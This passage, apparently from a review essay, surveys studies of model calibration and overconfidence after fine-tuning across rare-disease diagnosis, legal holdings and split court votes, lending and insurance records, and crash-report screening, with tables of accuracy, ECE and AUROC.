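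However, the program may have had an unfair advantage, because one curator created 98.7% of the patient records and also wrote many entries in the disease profiles. The 25.6% accuracy was measured after removing profile entries supported only by the patient's own publication. When the researchers removed every entry that this publication supported, including those that other publications confirmed, accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell to 5.2%. On three independent collections of patients, it was 23% overall but ranged from 0% to 54%. Difficulty probably does not fully explain the small models' failure, but how much it explains is uncertain.

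The less rare group contains only 81 diseases, and neurofibromatosis type 1 accounts for over a third of its patients. A model that is accurate on this one disease will score well on the group. If every disease counts equally, the small models are two to six times as accurate on the less rare group as on the rarer group, instead of about nine to 25 times. A disease that is rare among people is also not necessarily rare in the training data. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared diseases that appear equally often in text. The gap between the groups remained, but there were too few matched pairs to rule out exposure during training as its cause.

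*Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 176 cases from *House M.D.*, a television drama about a doctor who solves medical mysteries. The models scored between 16% and 39%, with newer generations doing up to 2.3 times as well as older ones. The diseases are rare, and mystery plots are usually both hard and misleading, so the scores can't show whether rarity, difficulty or misdirection caused the errors.

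### Conflicting evidence and critical conditions

Conflicting evidence may also make a model overconfident when the disease is common. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model was right every time in most test conditions, although its mean confidence was only 75% to 85%. The exception was a condition in which signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease conflicted with signs of depression, where the model's mean confidence was 72.8% but it was right in only four of nine trials. A well-calibrated model with that confidence would do this badly by chance about 7% of the time, and this was the worst of several conditions. The result is a reason to test ambiguous cases separately, but it isn't firm evidence of overconfidence.

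The evidence on critical conditions is equally limited. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to help clinics in sub-Saharan Africa diagnose patients offline. The fine-tuned model's ECE was 0.275. The researchers found that calibration was worst for critical conditions, but they used only ten test cases, one for each of ten categories, so each level of severity can have had only a few. They also compared the levels by Brier score, which gets worse when either calibration or accuracy falls. Accuracy was lower on the critical cases, so their worse score may partly reflect that.

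Critical conditions are not necessarily rare in the training data. Walusimbi and colleagues gave extra weight to several life-threatening ones, including cerebral malaria and eclampsia. The test cases came from the same templates as most of the training data, so the tests did not measure how the model handles unfamiliar patients. The researchers compared the accuracy of the fine-tuned and original models but reported no calibration results for the original. They didn't trust the model's probabilities, so they designed the interface to emphasise the order of the diagnoses and a severity label.

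### Medical models and their originals

Medical fine-tuning often improves accuracy on rare diseases. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 medically tuned models with the general models they came from. Of the 13, 12 did better than their originals on ReDis-QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about rare diseases.

The benefit may depend on the form of the question. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, models had to name the disease themselves. On ultra-rare diseases, OpenBioLLM-8B did one percentage point worse than Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers treat as its general counterpart. That difference is about nine patients, so it could be due to chance.

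Ren and colleagues also built MR-Bench from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. A model receives a patient's diagnoses and history and must choose the missing medications or the right procedures from eight options. Some of the wrong medications have known dangerous interactions with the correct one.

| Model | Licensing-exam questions: original, tuned | Hospital records: original, tuned |
|---|---|---|
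| MedGemma-4B | 46.2%, 59.7% | 37.1%, 26.9% |
| m1-7B | 58.2%, 71.9% | 40.4%, 39.1% |
| ClinicalGPT-R1 | 58.2%, 43.1% | 40.4%, 32.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (from Qwen) | 58.2%, 66.4% | 40.4%, 41.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (from Llama) | 51.8%, 72.3% | 28.5%, 37.3% |
| UltraMedical | 51.8%, 69.8% | 28.5%, 40.9% |

MedGemma-4B and m1-7B improved on exam questions but did worse on hospital records than the models they were fine-tuned from. A hospital that chose MedGemma-4B over the original because of its exam results would have gotten a worse model for its patients. ClinicalGPT-R1 got worse on both, apparently because of irregularities in its weights. The other ten models improved on hospital records.

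The original model mattered for accuracy, as it did for calibration in the comparisons outside medicine. All nine models built on Llama scored higher on the records than the Llama models they started from, but those had scored only 28% to 30%. The two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 had similar medical training, yet the one built on the weaker Llama model gained almost 9 points and the one built on Qwen gained less than 1.

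MR-Bench tests realistic cases, but Ren and colleagues removed infrequent diagnoses, procedures and medications when they built it. Their results for MedGemma-4B show that fine-tuning can improve exam scores while harming decisions about fairly ordinary patients. The researchers measured only accuracy, so the results don't show whether the model became more confident in its wrong decisions.

### Overconfidence about medical words

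UltraMedical gained about 8 points on the rare-disease questions and 12 on hospital records, so its medical training helped on some tasks. But Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found that it did worse than the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. The first was to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The second was to read a note from a patient's record and decide whether a given word was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. Half of the words in the second task were jargon, so guessing would score 50%.

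| | General model | Medically tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing definitions, accuracy | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Identifying jargon, accuracy | 58.8% | 53.1% |
| Jargon errors where the other model was right | 197 | 368 |
| Of these, ordinary words called jargon | 1 | 367 |
| Of these, jargon called ordinary | 196 | 1 |
| Mean margin on these errors | 1.64 | 3.04 |

The difference on definitions could be due to chance, but the difference on identifying jargon is too large for that. On both tasks, the tuned model was more overconfident than the general model and was right less often when its confidence was high.

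The margin is the difference between the scores of the two options. If these are the only options, a margin of 1.64 gives the chosen answer a probability of 84%, and a margin of 3.04 gives it 95%. If an office reviewed every answer below 90%, a person would check a typical error by the general model but not a typical error by the tuned model.

The models disagreed on 565 words, and the tuned model labelled 563 of them as jargon. It applied the label to everyday words such as "elevated" and to widely understood ones such as "vaccination". The general model made the opposite mistake. For example, it labelled "dressings" in a surgical note as an everyday word. Fine-tuning on medical text may have taught the model to treat any word in a clinical note as specialised.

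A preference for "yes" could produce the same pattern. Li and Wagle found that narrow fine-tuning made a model answer "yes" too often, and here "yes" always meant jargon. Keng and Sun reversed the order of the options and reworded the question, and the tuned model still did worse. But "yes" still meant jargon in every version, so these tests cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The words that misled the tuned model were also common in medical records. The result is evidence that the model made confident errors when asked an unfamiliar question about familiar material, which is different from being overconfident about a patient with a rare disease.

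### Where the extra confidence came from

Keng and Sun then looked inside the models to see whether fine-tuning had moved medical knowledge or only changed how strongly the models relied on it. A language model of this type computes each option's score by adding up contributions from its components. These are attention heads, which bring together information from different words, and feed-forward blocks, which process the information at each position. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,056 components. If component $j$ contributes $c_j$ to the score of an option, the total is

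$$\text{score}=\sum_{j=1}^{1056}w_j\,c_j$$

All the weights $w_j$ normally equal 1. Researchers can test one component by using only its contribution to determine the answer. They can also change the weights without altering anything else in the model.

The same four components were best at choosing definitions in both models. The full rankings were also similar, with a correlation of 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for identifying jargon, where 1 means identical order. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have left the relevant knowledge largely in the same places.

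The researchers next learned new weights from 1,200 examples of the jargon task. This raised the tuned model's accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%, about halfway to the general model's 58.8%. The same procedure lowered the general model's accuracy by 1 point. In the tuned model, it removed almost all the influence of two components that favoured the answer "jargon". The tuned model had classified "tablet" as jargon by a margin of about 2, but it correctly classified the word as ordinary with the new weights. Both components were among the best at choosing definitions, so a change that improves one task could harm another.

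Fine-tuning therefore appears to have strengthened a few existing components that push towards one answer, which is a more specific cause than a general growth in scores. Temperature scaling could lower the model's confidence but not correct its answers on words like "tablet". The analysis measures only what each component adds directly to the final scores, so it could miss changes in how components influence one another. Keng and Sun report the effect of the new weights on accuracy but not on calibration.

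Medical text may not be the only cause of the overconfidence. Ren and colleagues report that UltraMedical's developers also used preference training, which Xiao and colleagues identified as a source of overconfidence in general models. Keng and Sun acknowledge that their comparison cannot isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning. They tried to train a controlled version, but the models were too unreliable to use.

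## Tests on legal questions and contested judgments

Keng and Sun could not isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning, but Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, compared one model before and after training on a single task. Demir asked models to say what a cited legal case had decided, and removed the right answer from almost a third of the questions.

A missing answer is a different problem from a contested or rare case. When no listed answer is right, a model should put most of its probability on "none of these". When judges disagree about a case, as adjusters do about the worn clutch, the model's confidence should stay moderate. If a case is rare but any specialist would give the same answer, the model should be unsure only if it can't work that answer out. The rainwater claim is rare, and it would also be contested if adjusters disagreed about it. Its answer would be missing if the policy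 required paying half but the model could only choose between paying in full and rejecting the claim.

### Choosing a holding when the right one is missing

When US judges cite a case, they often add a short note stating its holding, which is what the court decided. CaseHOLD, an existing dataset, removes this note from a passage and offers five holdings to choose from. One is the holding the judge wrote, and the other four are similarly worded holdings from other citations. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 test questions, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the sixth option was correct.

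In one of these questions, a court cites *In re Bernal* and declines to introduce a remedy that looks better for the appellant only in hindsight. The options include holdings on prison conditions and on the retroactive award of benefits. The replacement holding, that raising a claim late is no different from pursuing a remedy late, comes from another case but sounds relevant because the passage is also about remedies and timing. All six general-purpose language models chose it, while three of the four typed decision models chose "none of these".

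Across all the questions where no option was the right holding, the general-purpose models still picked one in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of cases. Jev did so in 30%, the lowest share, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions that did have a right answer. In a pilot on 1,000 questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna, a general model he had not fine-tuned, to state its confidence. When the right holding was missing, it picked another 60% of the time, with a mean confidence of 0.91. An office that accepted answers at 0.9 confidence would accept many of these errors.

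Models also overlook missing evidence in questions about statutes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave models only part of the material they needed, so the correct response was to say that the material was insufficient. GPT-4o said so in 72% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 54%.

### More accurate, better calibrated and less cautious

Demir then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 questions of the same form. One version learned from the correct answers and another from the probabilities Jev gave each option.

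| Version | Accuracy | Wrong picks | Needless abstentions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.658 | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.777 | 0.025 |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.889 | 0.023 |
| Jev | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.784 | 0.056 |

Accuracy covers all 5,314 questions. Wrong picks are a percentage of the 1,670 questions with no right holding, and needless abstentions are a percentage of the 3,644 that have one. AUROC here is the chance that a random question with no right holding gets a higher probability of "none of these" than a random question that has one.

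Training on correct answers raised accuracy by 31 points and almost eliminated needless abstentions, but wrong picks rose from 21.8% to 38.1%. This increase does not show that the model became worse at noticing when the answer was missing, because the original model chose "none of these" on about 64% of all questions and so was often right by default when the answer was missing. Only 38% of its abstentions were correct, compared with 80% after training.

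The fine-tuned model's higher AUROC also means it was better at distinguishing questions whose correct answer was missing from those whose correct answer was present. A law firm could make it abstain more readily, until it abstained needlessly on 58.1% of questions, as the original did. If it then correctly abstained on a share $t$ of the questions with no correct answer, its AUROC could be at most $0.581t+0.419$. An AUROC of 0.889 therefore requires $t$ to be at least 0.81, so the model would pick a wrong answer on at most 19% of those questions. The fine-tuned model could be at least as cautious as the original with the same rate of needless abstention, although it was less cautious by default.

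The wrong-pick rate also leaves out wrong holdings chosen when the right one was on the list. If we include them, the published rates imply that the number of wrong holdings rose from about 880 to 1,070 after fine-tuning, but fell from 47% to 27% of all the holdings the model picked, because it answered many more questions. A lawyer who relied on a holding from the fine-tuned model would be less likely to get a wrong one, but a firm that ran every question through it would collect more wrong citations.

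ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.023. The original model's accuracy and ECE add up to 94%, so its mean confidence was probably close to 94%. After training, mean confidence must have been within 2.3 points of the 74.9% accuracy. Confidence therefore fell as accuracy rose, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for the test set as a whole.

However, Demir did not report ECE separately for questions with a missing answer. The fine-tuned model was right on 61.9% of these and about 81% of the others. If its mean confidence was 75% on both, it would have been overconfident by 13 points when the answer was missing and underconfident by 6 points otherwise, and these errors would have cancelled out in the overall ECE. On the same assumption, the original model would have been overconfident by about 16 points when the answer was missing. So calibration on those questions may have barely changed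 even though overall ECE improved twentyfold.

Missing answers were also a normal part of the training data. A company's records may contain few of them. Li and Wagle's intent set also had few, so their model learned to almost rule out "none of these". Demir trained each version once, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

The version trained on Jev's probabilities became cautious like Jev, although it was not trained on correct answers. It chose only about 40 fewer wrong holdings in total than the version trained on correct answers, while making more mistakes when the right holding was on the list and abstaining needlessly about 630 more times. The two versions had almost identical ECE, so a firm could not have told from ECE that one abstains needlessly more than three times as often as the other.

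### When the judges disagree

The European Court of Human Rights publishes how its judges voted, so researchers can check whether a model is unsure about the cases that divided them. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected the votes on 17,604 alleged violations for *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, a study of an older generation of models. Each alleged violation pairs a case with an article of the European Convention on Human Rights. About 7% of the votes were split. The researchers fine-tuned LegalBERT, a small language model pretrained on legal texts, on cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019.

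Suppose five of seven judges find a violation. The official outcome is a violation, so ordinary calibration counts a prediction of "violation" as simply right. A model calibrated to the judges should instead give a violation a probability of 5/7, or 71%. Xu and colleagues measured the distance between the model's probabilities $p_k$ and the judges' vote shares $q_k$:

$$\mathrm{DistCE}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k-p_k|$$

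For a yes-or-no question, this is the difference between the model's probability of a violation and the share of judges who found one. A model that gave 99% in the example would differ from the judges' share by 28 points.

| Model | ECE in points: unanimous, split | Distance from votes in points: unanimous, split |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on outcomes | 23.3, 29.9 | 25.1, 41.0 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 3.0, 8.0 | 37.2, 28.3 |
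| Fine-tuned on vote shares | 22.0, 28.5 | 24.7, 40.7 |

The model fine-tuned on outcomes was badly calibrated on unanimous decisions and worse on split ones, where its predictions were also less accurate. On split votes, its predicted probability differed from the judges' vote share by an average of 41 percentage points. How difficult a case was for the model had almost no correlation with how deeply the judges disagreed (−0.07).

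Temperature scaling seems to bring the model closer to the judges on split votes, but only because it makes the model less confident in every case. The temperature used, 5.5, turns a probability of 99% into 70%. This cuts the gap between the model's probability and the share of judges who voted for a violation from 28 points to less than 2 when the vote is five to two, but widens it from 1 point to 30 when the vote is unanimous. Scaling also leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so it cannot help an office find the contested cases.

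Training on vote shares instead of outcomes hardly helped, probably because about 93% of the votes were unanimous, so most training targets stayed the same. In about 60% of the split votes in seven-judge chambers, a single judge dissented, which lowers the target only from 1 to 0.86.

These results support the claim that fine-tuned models are more overconfident on contested cases, but they don't show that fine-tuning made the difference larger. LegalBERT can't classify cases before fine-tuning, so there is no earlier confidence to compare with. The test set also had only 112 split votes, and split votes were uncommon in the training data, so their rarity may have contributed to the overconfidence.

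More recently, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, tested whether models could tell when a passage from a French civil court judgment applies an article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two legal experts labelled 1,015 pairs of passage and article, and a third settled the 339 on which they disagreed. The best combination of models had a calibration error of 0.30 on the disputed pairs and 0.15 on the others. The models stayed confident on the disputed pairs even when wrong.

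One disputed passage describes a copy of a credit agreement as only a "beginning of proof in writing". The model predicted with 87% confidence that the court was applying article 1361 of the Civil Code, which contains the same phrase. The third expert disagreed, because consumer credit has its own rules of proof. An insurance model could make a similar mistake if a claim used the wording of one clause but fell under another.

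In Floro and colleagues' study, the models wrongly accepted 14.3% of the disputed pairs that should have been rejected and 8.4% of the undisputed ones. The researchers also report that two thirds of the wrongly accepted pairs were disputed, but that figure exaggerates the effect because 56% of all the pairs that should have been rejected were disputed. They had selected pairs that another model, o3, had accepted, so the dataset contains more difficult pairs than a random sample would.

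Agreement between models is not a reliable sign of a correct answer in contested cases. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models on questions from real cases that had divided the judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with the court only slightly more than half the time, and all three models agreed with one another more often than with the court. The summaries given to the models may have favoured one side, which would have pushed all three towards the same answer.

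### Reasons that opinions leave out

Judges can also disagree for reasons they don't write down. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The case had four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which should not have affected the result, and an earlier decision supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. They gave GPT-4o each version 25 times.

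When the earlier decision supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs for the sympathetic defendant and in 24 for the unsympathetic one. The published differences imply that the judges upheld it about 40% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and every time for the unsympathetic one, yet the judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy. The size of this effect is uncertain because the 31 judges were split among four versions, but overall, sympathy had a statistically significant effect on their decisions.

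Posner and Saran conclude that fine-tuning on published opinions is unlikely to teach a model to consider sympathy for the defendant, although they did not test this. If half of the defendants in such appeals were sympathetic, the judges would uphold about 70% of the convictions. A model that learned only from the reasons stated in the opinions could be almost certain that the judges would uphold each conviction, making it overconfident by nearly 30 percentage points.

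Training on outcomes would reduce this problem for common cases, because conflicting records keep the model's confidence down. If the files described the defendants, the model could even learn the pattern, although no opinion states it. A rare kind of case with only one past decision would have no conflicting records to lower the model's confidence. An insurer has the same problem if adjusters sometimes pay doubtful claims to keep good customers and record only the clause that allowed payment.

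Published judgments have another weakness as training data, because courts often settle the wording of the facts only after they know the outcome. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes much research on predicting judgments as classification in hindsight. A model trained and tested on such facts could look accurate and well calibrated but do worse on a pending case, where nobody has yet selected the facts to fit a decision.

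### Rare cases and changing law

Research on rare legal cases mostly measures accuracy. *ASP2LJ* (2025) found that models did worse as case types became rarer. The best score on its civil and administrative tasks was 18.6% for rare cases, compared with 47.6% for an ordinary dataset. Fine-tuning can still help with such cases. *GLARE* (2025) reports that fine-tuned BERT models distinguished rare and easily confused criminal charges better than much larger general models did.

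Santosh and colleagues studied confidence using cases from the European Court of Human Rights, grouped by how often the court finds each article violated. Contrary to the hypothesis, their models were more overconfident on the articles violated most often. But the models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each article. For an article violated in fewer than 1% of cases, a model can nearly always be right by answering "no". The result therefore provides little evidence about confidence in the few cases where such an article was violated.

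Their comparison of pretrained models is more relevant. Three legal models of similar size ranked right answers above wrong ones better than a general model did. Among those three, though, models that had seen more of the court's own texts in pretraining did worse at this ranking. The two that had seen those texts were also more accurate than the third. Specialised training thus helped up to a point, although the models also differed in other ways.

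Cases that were once rare can become common when the law changes. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) fine-tuned four models on Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from 2008 to 2013 and tested them on decisions made after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Their F1 scores, which combine the errors on each possible outcome, fell by 11 to 27 points, with the largest drop from 68.2 to 41.0. A copy of the model with the largest drop scored 59.1 on the later decisions when trained on decisions from that period, so about 9 of the 27 points probably reflect harder cases and the other 18 outdated training data. Retraining general-purpose models on each period in order recovered most of the loss without making them worse on older cases. Ovcharov did not measure confidence, so it isn't clear whether the outdated models' confidence fell along with their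 accuracy.

A change in how often each outcome occurs can severely worsen calibration by itself. Saka (2026) tested two general models, without fine-tuning them, on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, half of them with a violation (*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*). Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.21 for GPT-5.5. Saka then combined each model's assessments of the individual facts using formulas that included the rate of violations in past cases, about 90%, and ECE rose to 0.46 for both. A model fine-tuned on records in which one outcome dominates could make the same error on cases where that outcome is less common.

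Training on past cases does not always produce false certainty. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting system on older US civil cases and tested it on about 20,000 later ones, using only documents filed before the outcome. The system correctly predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle 61% of the time. When it put the probability of a win above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and when it put the probability of a loss above 90%, it was right 95% of the time. It made such confident forecasts for only about one document in twenty.

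The system was a set of decision trees, not a fine-tuned language model. For each filing, it received the outcomes of the most similar earlier cases and a measure of how similar they were, information that a language model usually lacks. It could therefore learn to make less confident forecasts when no earlier case was close. Lera and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for filings without close precedents, where the reliability of the system's confident forecasts would matter most.

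## Studies of lending, insurance and crash records

Lera and colleagues could check their forecasts because every lawsuit they tested had ended in a win, a loss or a settlement. A lender cannot check its forecasts for the applicants it rejects, because nobody can observe whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed, so a model trained on those outcomes learns only about people the lender approved.

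Insurance files record what an adjuster decided, and the adjuster may have been wrong. If an insurer wrongly rejects a claim and the customer doesn't appeal, that rejection looks the same in the files as a correct one. A model fine-tuned on the files learns to predict adjusters' decisions, and a test against the same files counts the model as right whenever it repeats their mistakes. More data of the same kind would not fix this, just as it would not supply the reasons that judges leave out of their opinions.

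### Applicants the lender always refuses

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, of which 500 come from people self-employed for less than a year, and it refuses all 500. A model fine-tuned on the lender's decisions will learn to answer "refuse" for such applicants with a confidence near 1. That confidence is almost perfectly calibrated to the lender's files, since all 500 were refused, but one cannot tell from the files whether refusing them was sensible.

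Suppose the lender trains a second model on repayments, and this model gives the newly self-employed a 30% chance of default. Their true default rate could be 10% or 50%, and the lender's files would be the same either way, because they contain no repayments from anyone in this group. If fine-tuning then lowered the estimate to 10%, the lender could not tell whether the model had improved. The lender therefore cannot make two of the four measurements that the hypothesis needs, the ones on atypical cases.

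Approving a few applicants as exceptions doesn't solve the problem. If loan officers approved 20 of the 500 because each had a guarantor, the 20 repayment histories show only how applicants with guarantors repay. The lender would learn more by lending to 50 applicants picked at random. With a default rate near 30%, it could estimate the true rate to within about 13 percentage points, but it would have to make loans it expects to lose money on. Some lenders instead use reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes from borrowers they approved. For a kind of applicant they have never approved, the estimate depends entirely on its assumptions.

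### Repairs that match the warranty records

Mo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on warranty claims to predict the repair a technician recorded. People compared 200 of its outputs with the recorded repairs and scored them on a six-step scale from 0 to 1. They gave 81.5% of the outputs at least 0.8, a score that allows for minor omissions. Without fine-tuning, the same model given a detailed prompt produced a usable answer for only 29.5% of the claims, and 64.4% of those answers scored at least 0.8.

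A match means that the model named the repair in the record. It doesn't show that the car needed the repair, that the repair fixed the car or that the warranty covered it. The model is meant to speed up an adjuster's approval, so 81.5% is not a rate of correct claim decisions.

Sometimes, though, the records do contain the right rule. Under US safety guidance, a tyre with a punctured side wall generally can't be repaired and should be replaced. Mo and colleagues found 2,953 claims that mentioned such damage, and technicians had repaired the tyre in only four of them. The fine-tuned model predicted one repair. Two models without fine-tuning predicted 262 and 65, probably because the general advice is that a garage can patch a puncture.

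In the same example, the model predicted only one repair, so it missed at least three of the four, yet its choice between repair and replacement matched the records in over 99.8% of the claims. The model was wrong on the atypical cases if the four technicians had found tyres that really were repairable, but better than its training data if they had broken the safety rule. An accuracy score based on the records would be the same either way.

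On a larger set of 1,500 claims, 79.1% of the outputs matched the recorded repair by an automatic measure of similarity, and about 314 did not. Mo and colleagues inspected 81 outputs that another language model had given low scores. Of these, 19 named the recorded repair in different words, and 16 were more or less specific than the technician's record. The other 46 were real errors: 23 named the wrong part, 17 left out a repair and 6 named the right part but the wrong action. Because the researchers inspected only about a quarter as many outputs as failed the similarity test, most of the mismatches are unexplained.

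Poor records account for some of the mismatches. Mo and colleagues classed 1,334 of the 1,500 claims as high quality, meaning that the record described a clear and consistent repair. The published shares imply that the model matched the recorded repair in about 86% of these claims and 21% of the other 166. Some records contain an adjuster's note or an unfinished diagnosis instead of a repair, and no model should be expected to reproduce those. But a filter for clear and consistent records could also remove claims with a surprising cause, such as the rainwater claim. These figures do not separate rare repairs from common ones.

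### Loans from 2013 and 2016

Lending records eventually show whether a borrower defaulted, at least for approved borrowers, so calibration can be measured by comparing the predicted probability of default with the share of borrowers who default. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) studied how calibration changes over time. They trained models on 134,804 loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The models were logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees, not language models.

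The models ranked borrowers about as well in 2016 as in 2013. AUROC, here the chance that a borrower who defaulted had a higher predicted risk than one who repaid, was between 0.61 and 0.66 in both years. But ECE on the 2016 loans was between 0.071 and 0.081. The default rate had risen 7.7 points, from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the models were apparently still predicting defaults at the 2013 rate. Adding a constant, chosen to match the 2016 default rate, to all of a model's scores reduced ECE to between 0.005 and 0.029. A lender could not have made this correction when granting the loans, because it requires knowing how many borrowers later defaulted.

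The audit found no strong evidence that the link between borrowers' characteristics and default had changed. Models trained on 2016 loans beat the older ones by at most 0.016 in AUROC. Shoeibi and colleagues also altered some of the 2016 labels to check whether their tests would detect the change. The tests clearly detected it only when 9.2% of the labels were altered, and only for one kind of model. Smaller changes in borrowers' behaviour could have gone unnoticed.

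Even the rise in defaults may be partly an artefact of missing outcomes. The dataset leaves out loans that borrowers were still repaying when it was compiled. Suppose that, out of 100 recent loans, 16 have ended in default, 50 have been repaid and 34 are still running. Leaving out the 34 gives a default rate of 16/66, or 24%, although only 16% of the loans have defaulted so far. Shoeibi and colleagues could not determine how much of the rise this explains, because the dataset includes neither the length of the loans nor the date it was compiled.

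A lender that checked only how well the model ranked borrowers would have missed a large calibration error. This is a case of distribution shift, so it doesn't show that calibration is worse on atypical borrowers.

### Miscalibration by race and gender

Calibration can also differ between groups of borrowers in the same year. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform had approved and priced automatically in 2019. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same borrower data using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They left out race and gender, as the platform was required to. Because lenders are not allowed to collect this information, the researchers used probabilities of race and gender estimated from names and places of residence.

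The substitute model was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but clearly underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers. It was also well calibrated for men but slightly overestimated the risk of women. The platform's own model probably made similar errors, because among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. Loans to Black borrowers also returned less, at 7.7% a year compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for the other three groups, which suggests that their interest rates were low for their risk.

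Adding race and gender to the substitute corrected its calibration but raised AUROC only from 0.665 to 0.667. US law forbids lenders to make this correction. The audit is weak evidence about the effect of rarity, because the model was also miscalibrated for women, who are not unusual borrowers. Coots and colleagues suggest that the permitted data may omit things that affect default, such as help from family, but they could not identify the cause of the miscalibration.

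The selective labels problem also limits the audit. The researchers had repayment data only for loans that the platform approved and the borrower accepted. They point out that a lender could refuse minority applicants at random, treat the rest fairly and still pass a test based on profits. Their results concern prices and cannot show whether the model was calibrated for rejected applicants.

### When a low base rate makes calibration look good

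*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 for people with thin files (little credit history) and 0.024 for everyone. This seems to contradict the idea that models are less well calibrated for unusual borrowers. The model was again not a language model, but a combination of logistic regression and XGBoost.

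The model in this study predicted whether a person had a bank account, not whether they would default on a loan. It used household surveys from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, which contain no credit files. Kanziga and colleagues classed people as thin-file if they scored low on an index of education, access to a mobile phone and formal employment.

Only 2.4% of the thin-file group had a bank account (about 37 of the 1,559 in the test), compared with 14.1% of all respondents. A model that gave everyone in the group a probability of zero would have an ECE of 0.024, which is better than 0.028, even though it would be completely certain and wrong about every account holder. Loan defaults raise the same problem. If 2% of borrowers default, a model that gives every borrower a zero probability of default has an ECE of 0.02.

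The Brier score also depends on the base rate. Predicting the average default rate $r$ for every borrower gives a score of $r(1-r)$. Two of the groups that Shoeibi and colleagues tested were credit-card loans from 2013, with a default rate of 13.2%, and all loans from 2016, with a rate of 23.3%. This constant prediction would score 0.115 on the first group and 0.179 on the second. Their models scored 0.112 to 0.115 on the first and 0.175 to 0.180 on the second, so most of the difference between the groups comes from their default rates rather than the quality of the predictions.

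One detail from the surveys does support the hypothesis that models misjudge atypical people. Kenyans were more likely to have bank accounts than people in the other countries, so logistic regression raised its predicted probability for everyone in Kenya. It therefore overestimated account ownership among atypical Kenyans, such as rural people with little education. XGBoost, trained on the logistic regression's errors, lowered the probabilities for these people.

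### What police narratives show about review

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, studied how many of a model's answers a person must check when a safety office searches crash reports for rare events. They asked Jev, TypeSafe's typed decision model, 27 questions, such as whether alcohol was involved, about each of 195,857 narratives by Texas police officers. Jev had not been fine-tuned on these records. Three people trained in transport safety then labelled a sample of 400 narratives, which yielded 2,416 usable judgments on 16 yes-or-no questions.

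Since always answering "no" gives a low error rate on rare events, Rafe and Das looked only at flagged records, those where Jev gave "yes" a probability above 0.5. They ranked these by probability and accepted as many as possible from the top without review, as long as at least 90% of the accepted flags were right. If $c(t)$ is the share of flags accepted at threshold $t$ and $\pi(t)$ is the share of those that are right, the share that a person must read is

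$$H=1-\max\{c(t) : \pi(t)\ge 0.9\}$$

The researchers chose the threshold on half of the narratives and tested it on the other half. The table gives results for nine of the questions.

| Question | Narratives where true | ECE | Flags that were right | Flags a person must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy mentioned | 0.2% | 0.011 | 100% | 5% |
| Animal involved | 1.9% | 0.015 | 100% | 0% |
| Alcohol involved | 3.0% | 0.026 | 88% | 5% |
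| Medical episode | 0.9% | 0.026 | 78% | 14% |
| Seat belt not worn | 0.2% | 0.027 | 29% | 64% |
| Vehicle defect | 3.9% | 0.032 | 96% | 0% |
| Hit and run | 16.1% | 0.035 | 99% | 0% |
| Intentional act | 0.2% | 0.035 | 33% | 68% |
| Wrong-way travel | 1.0% | 0.046 | 42% | 72% |

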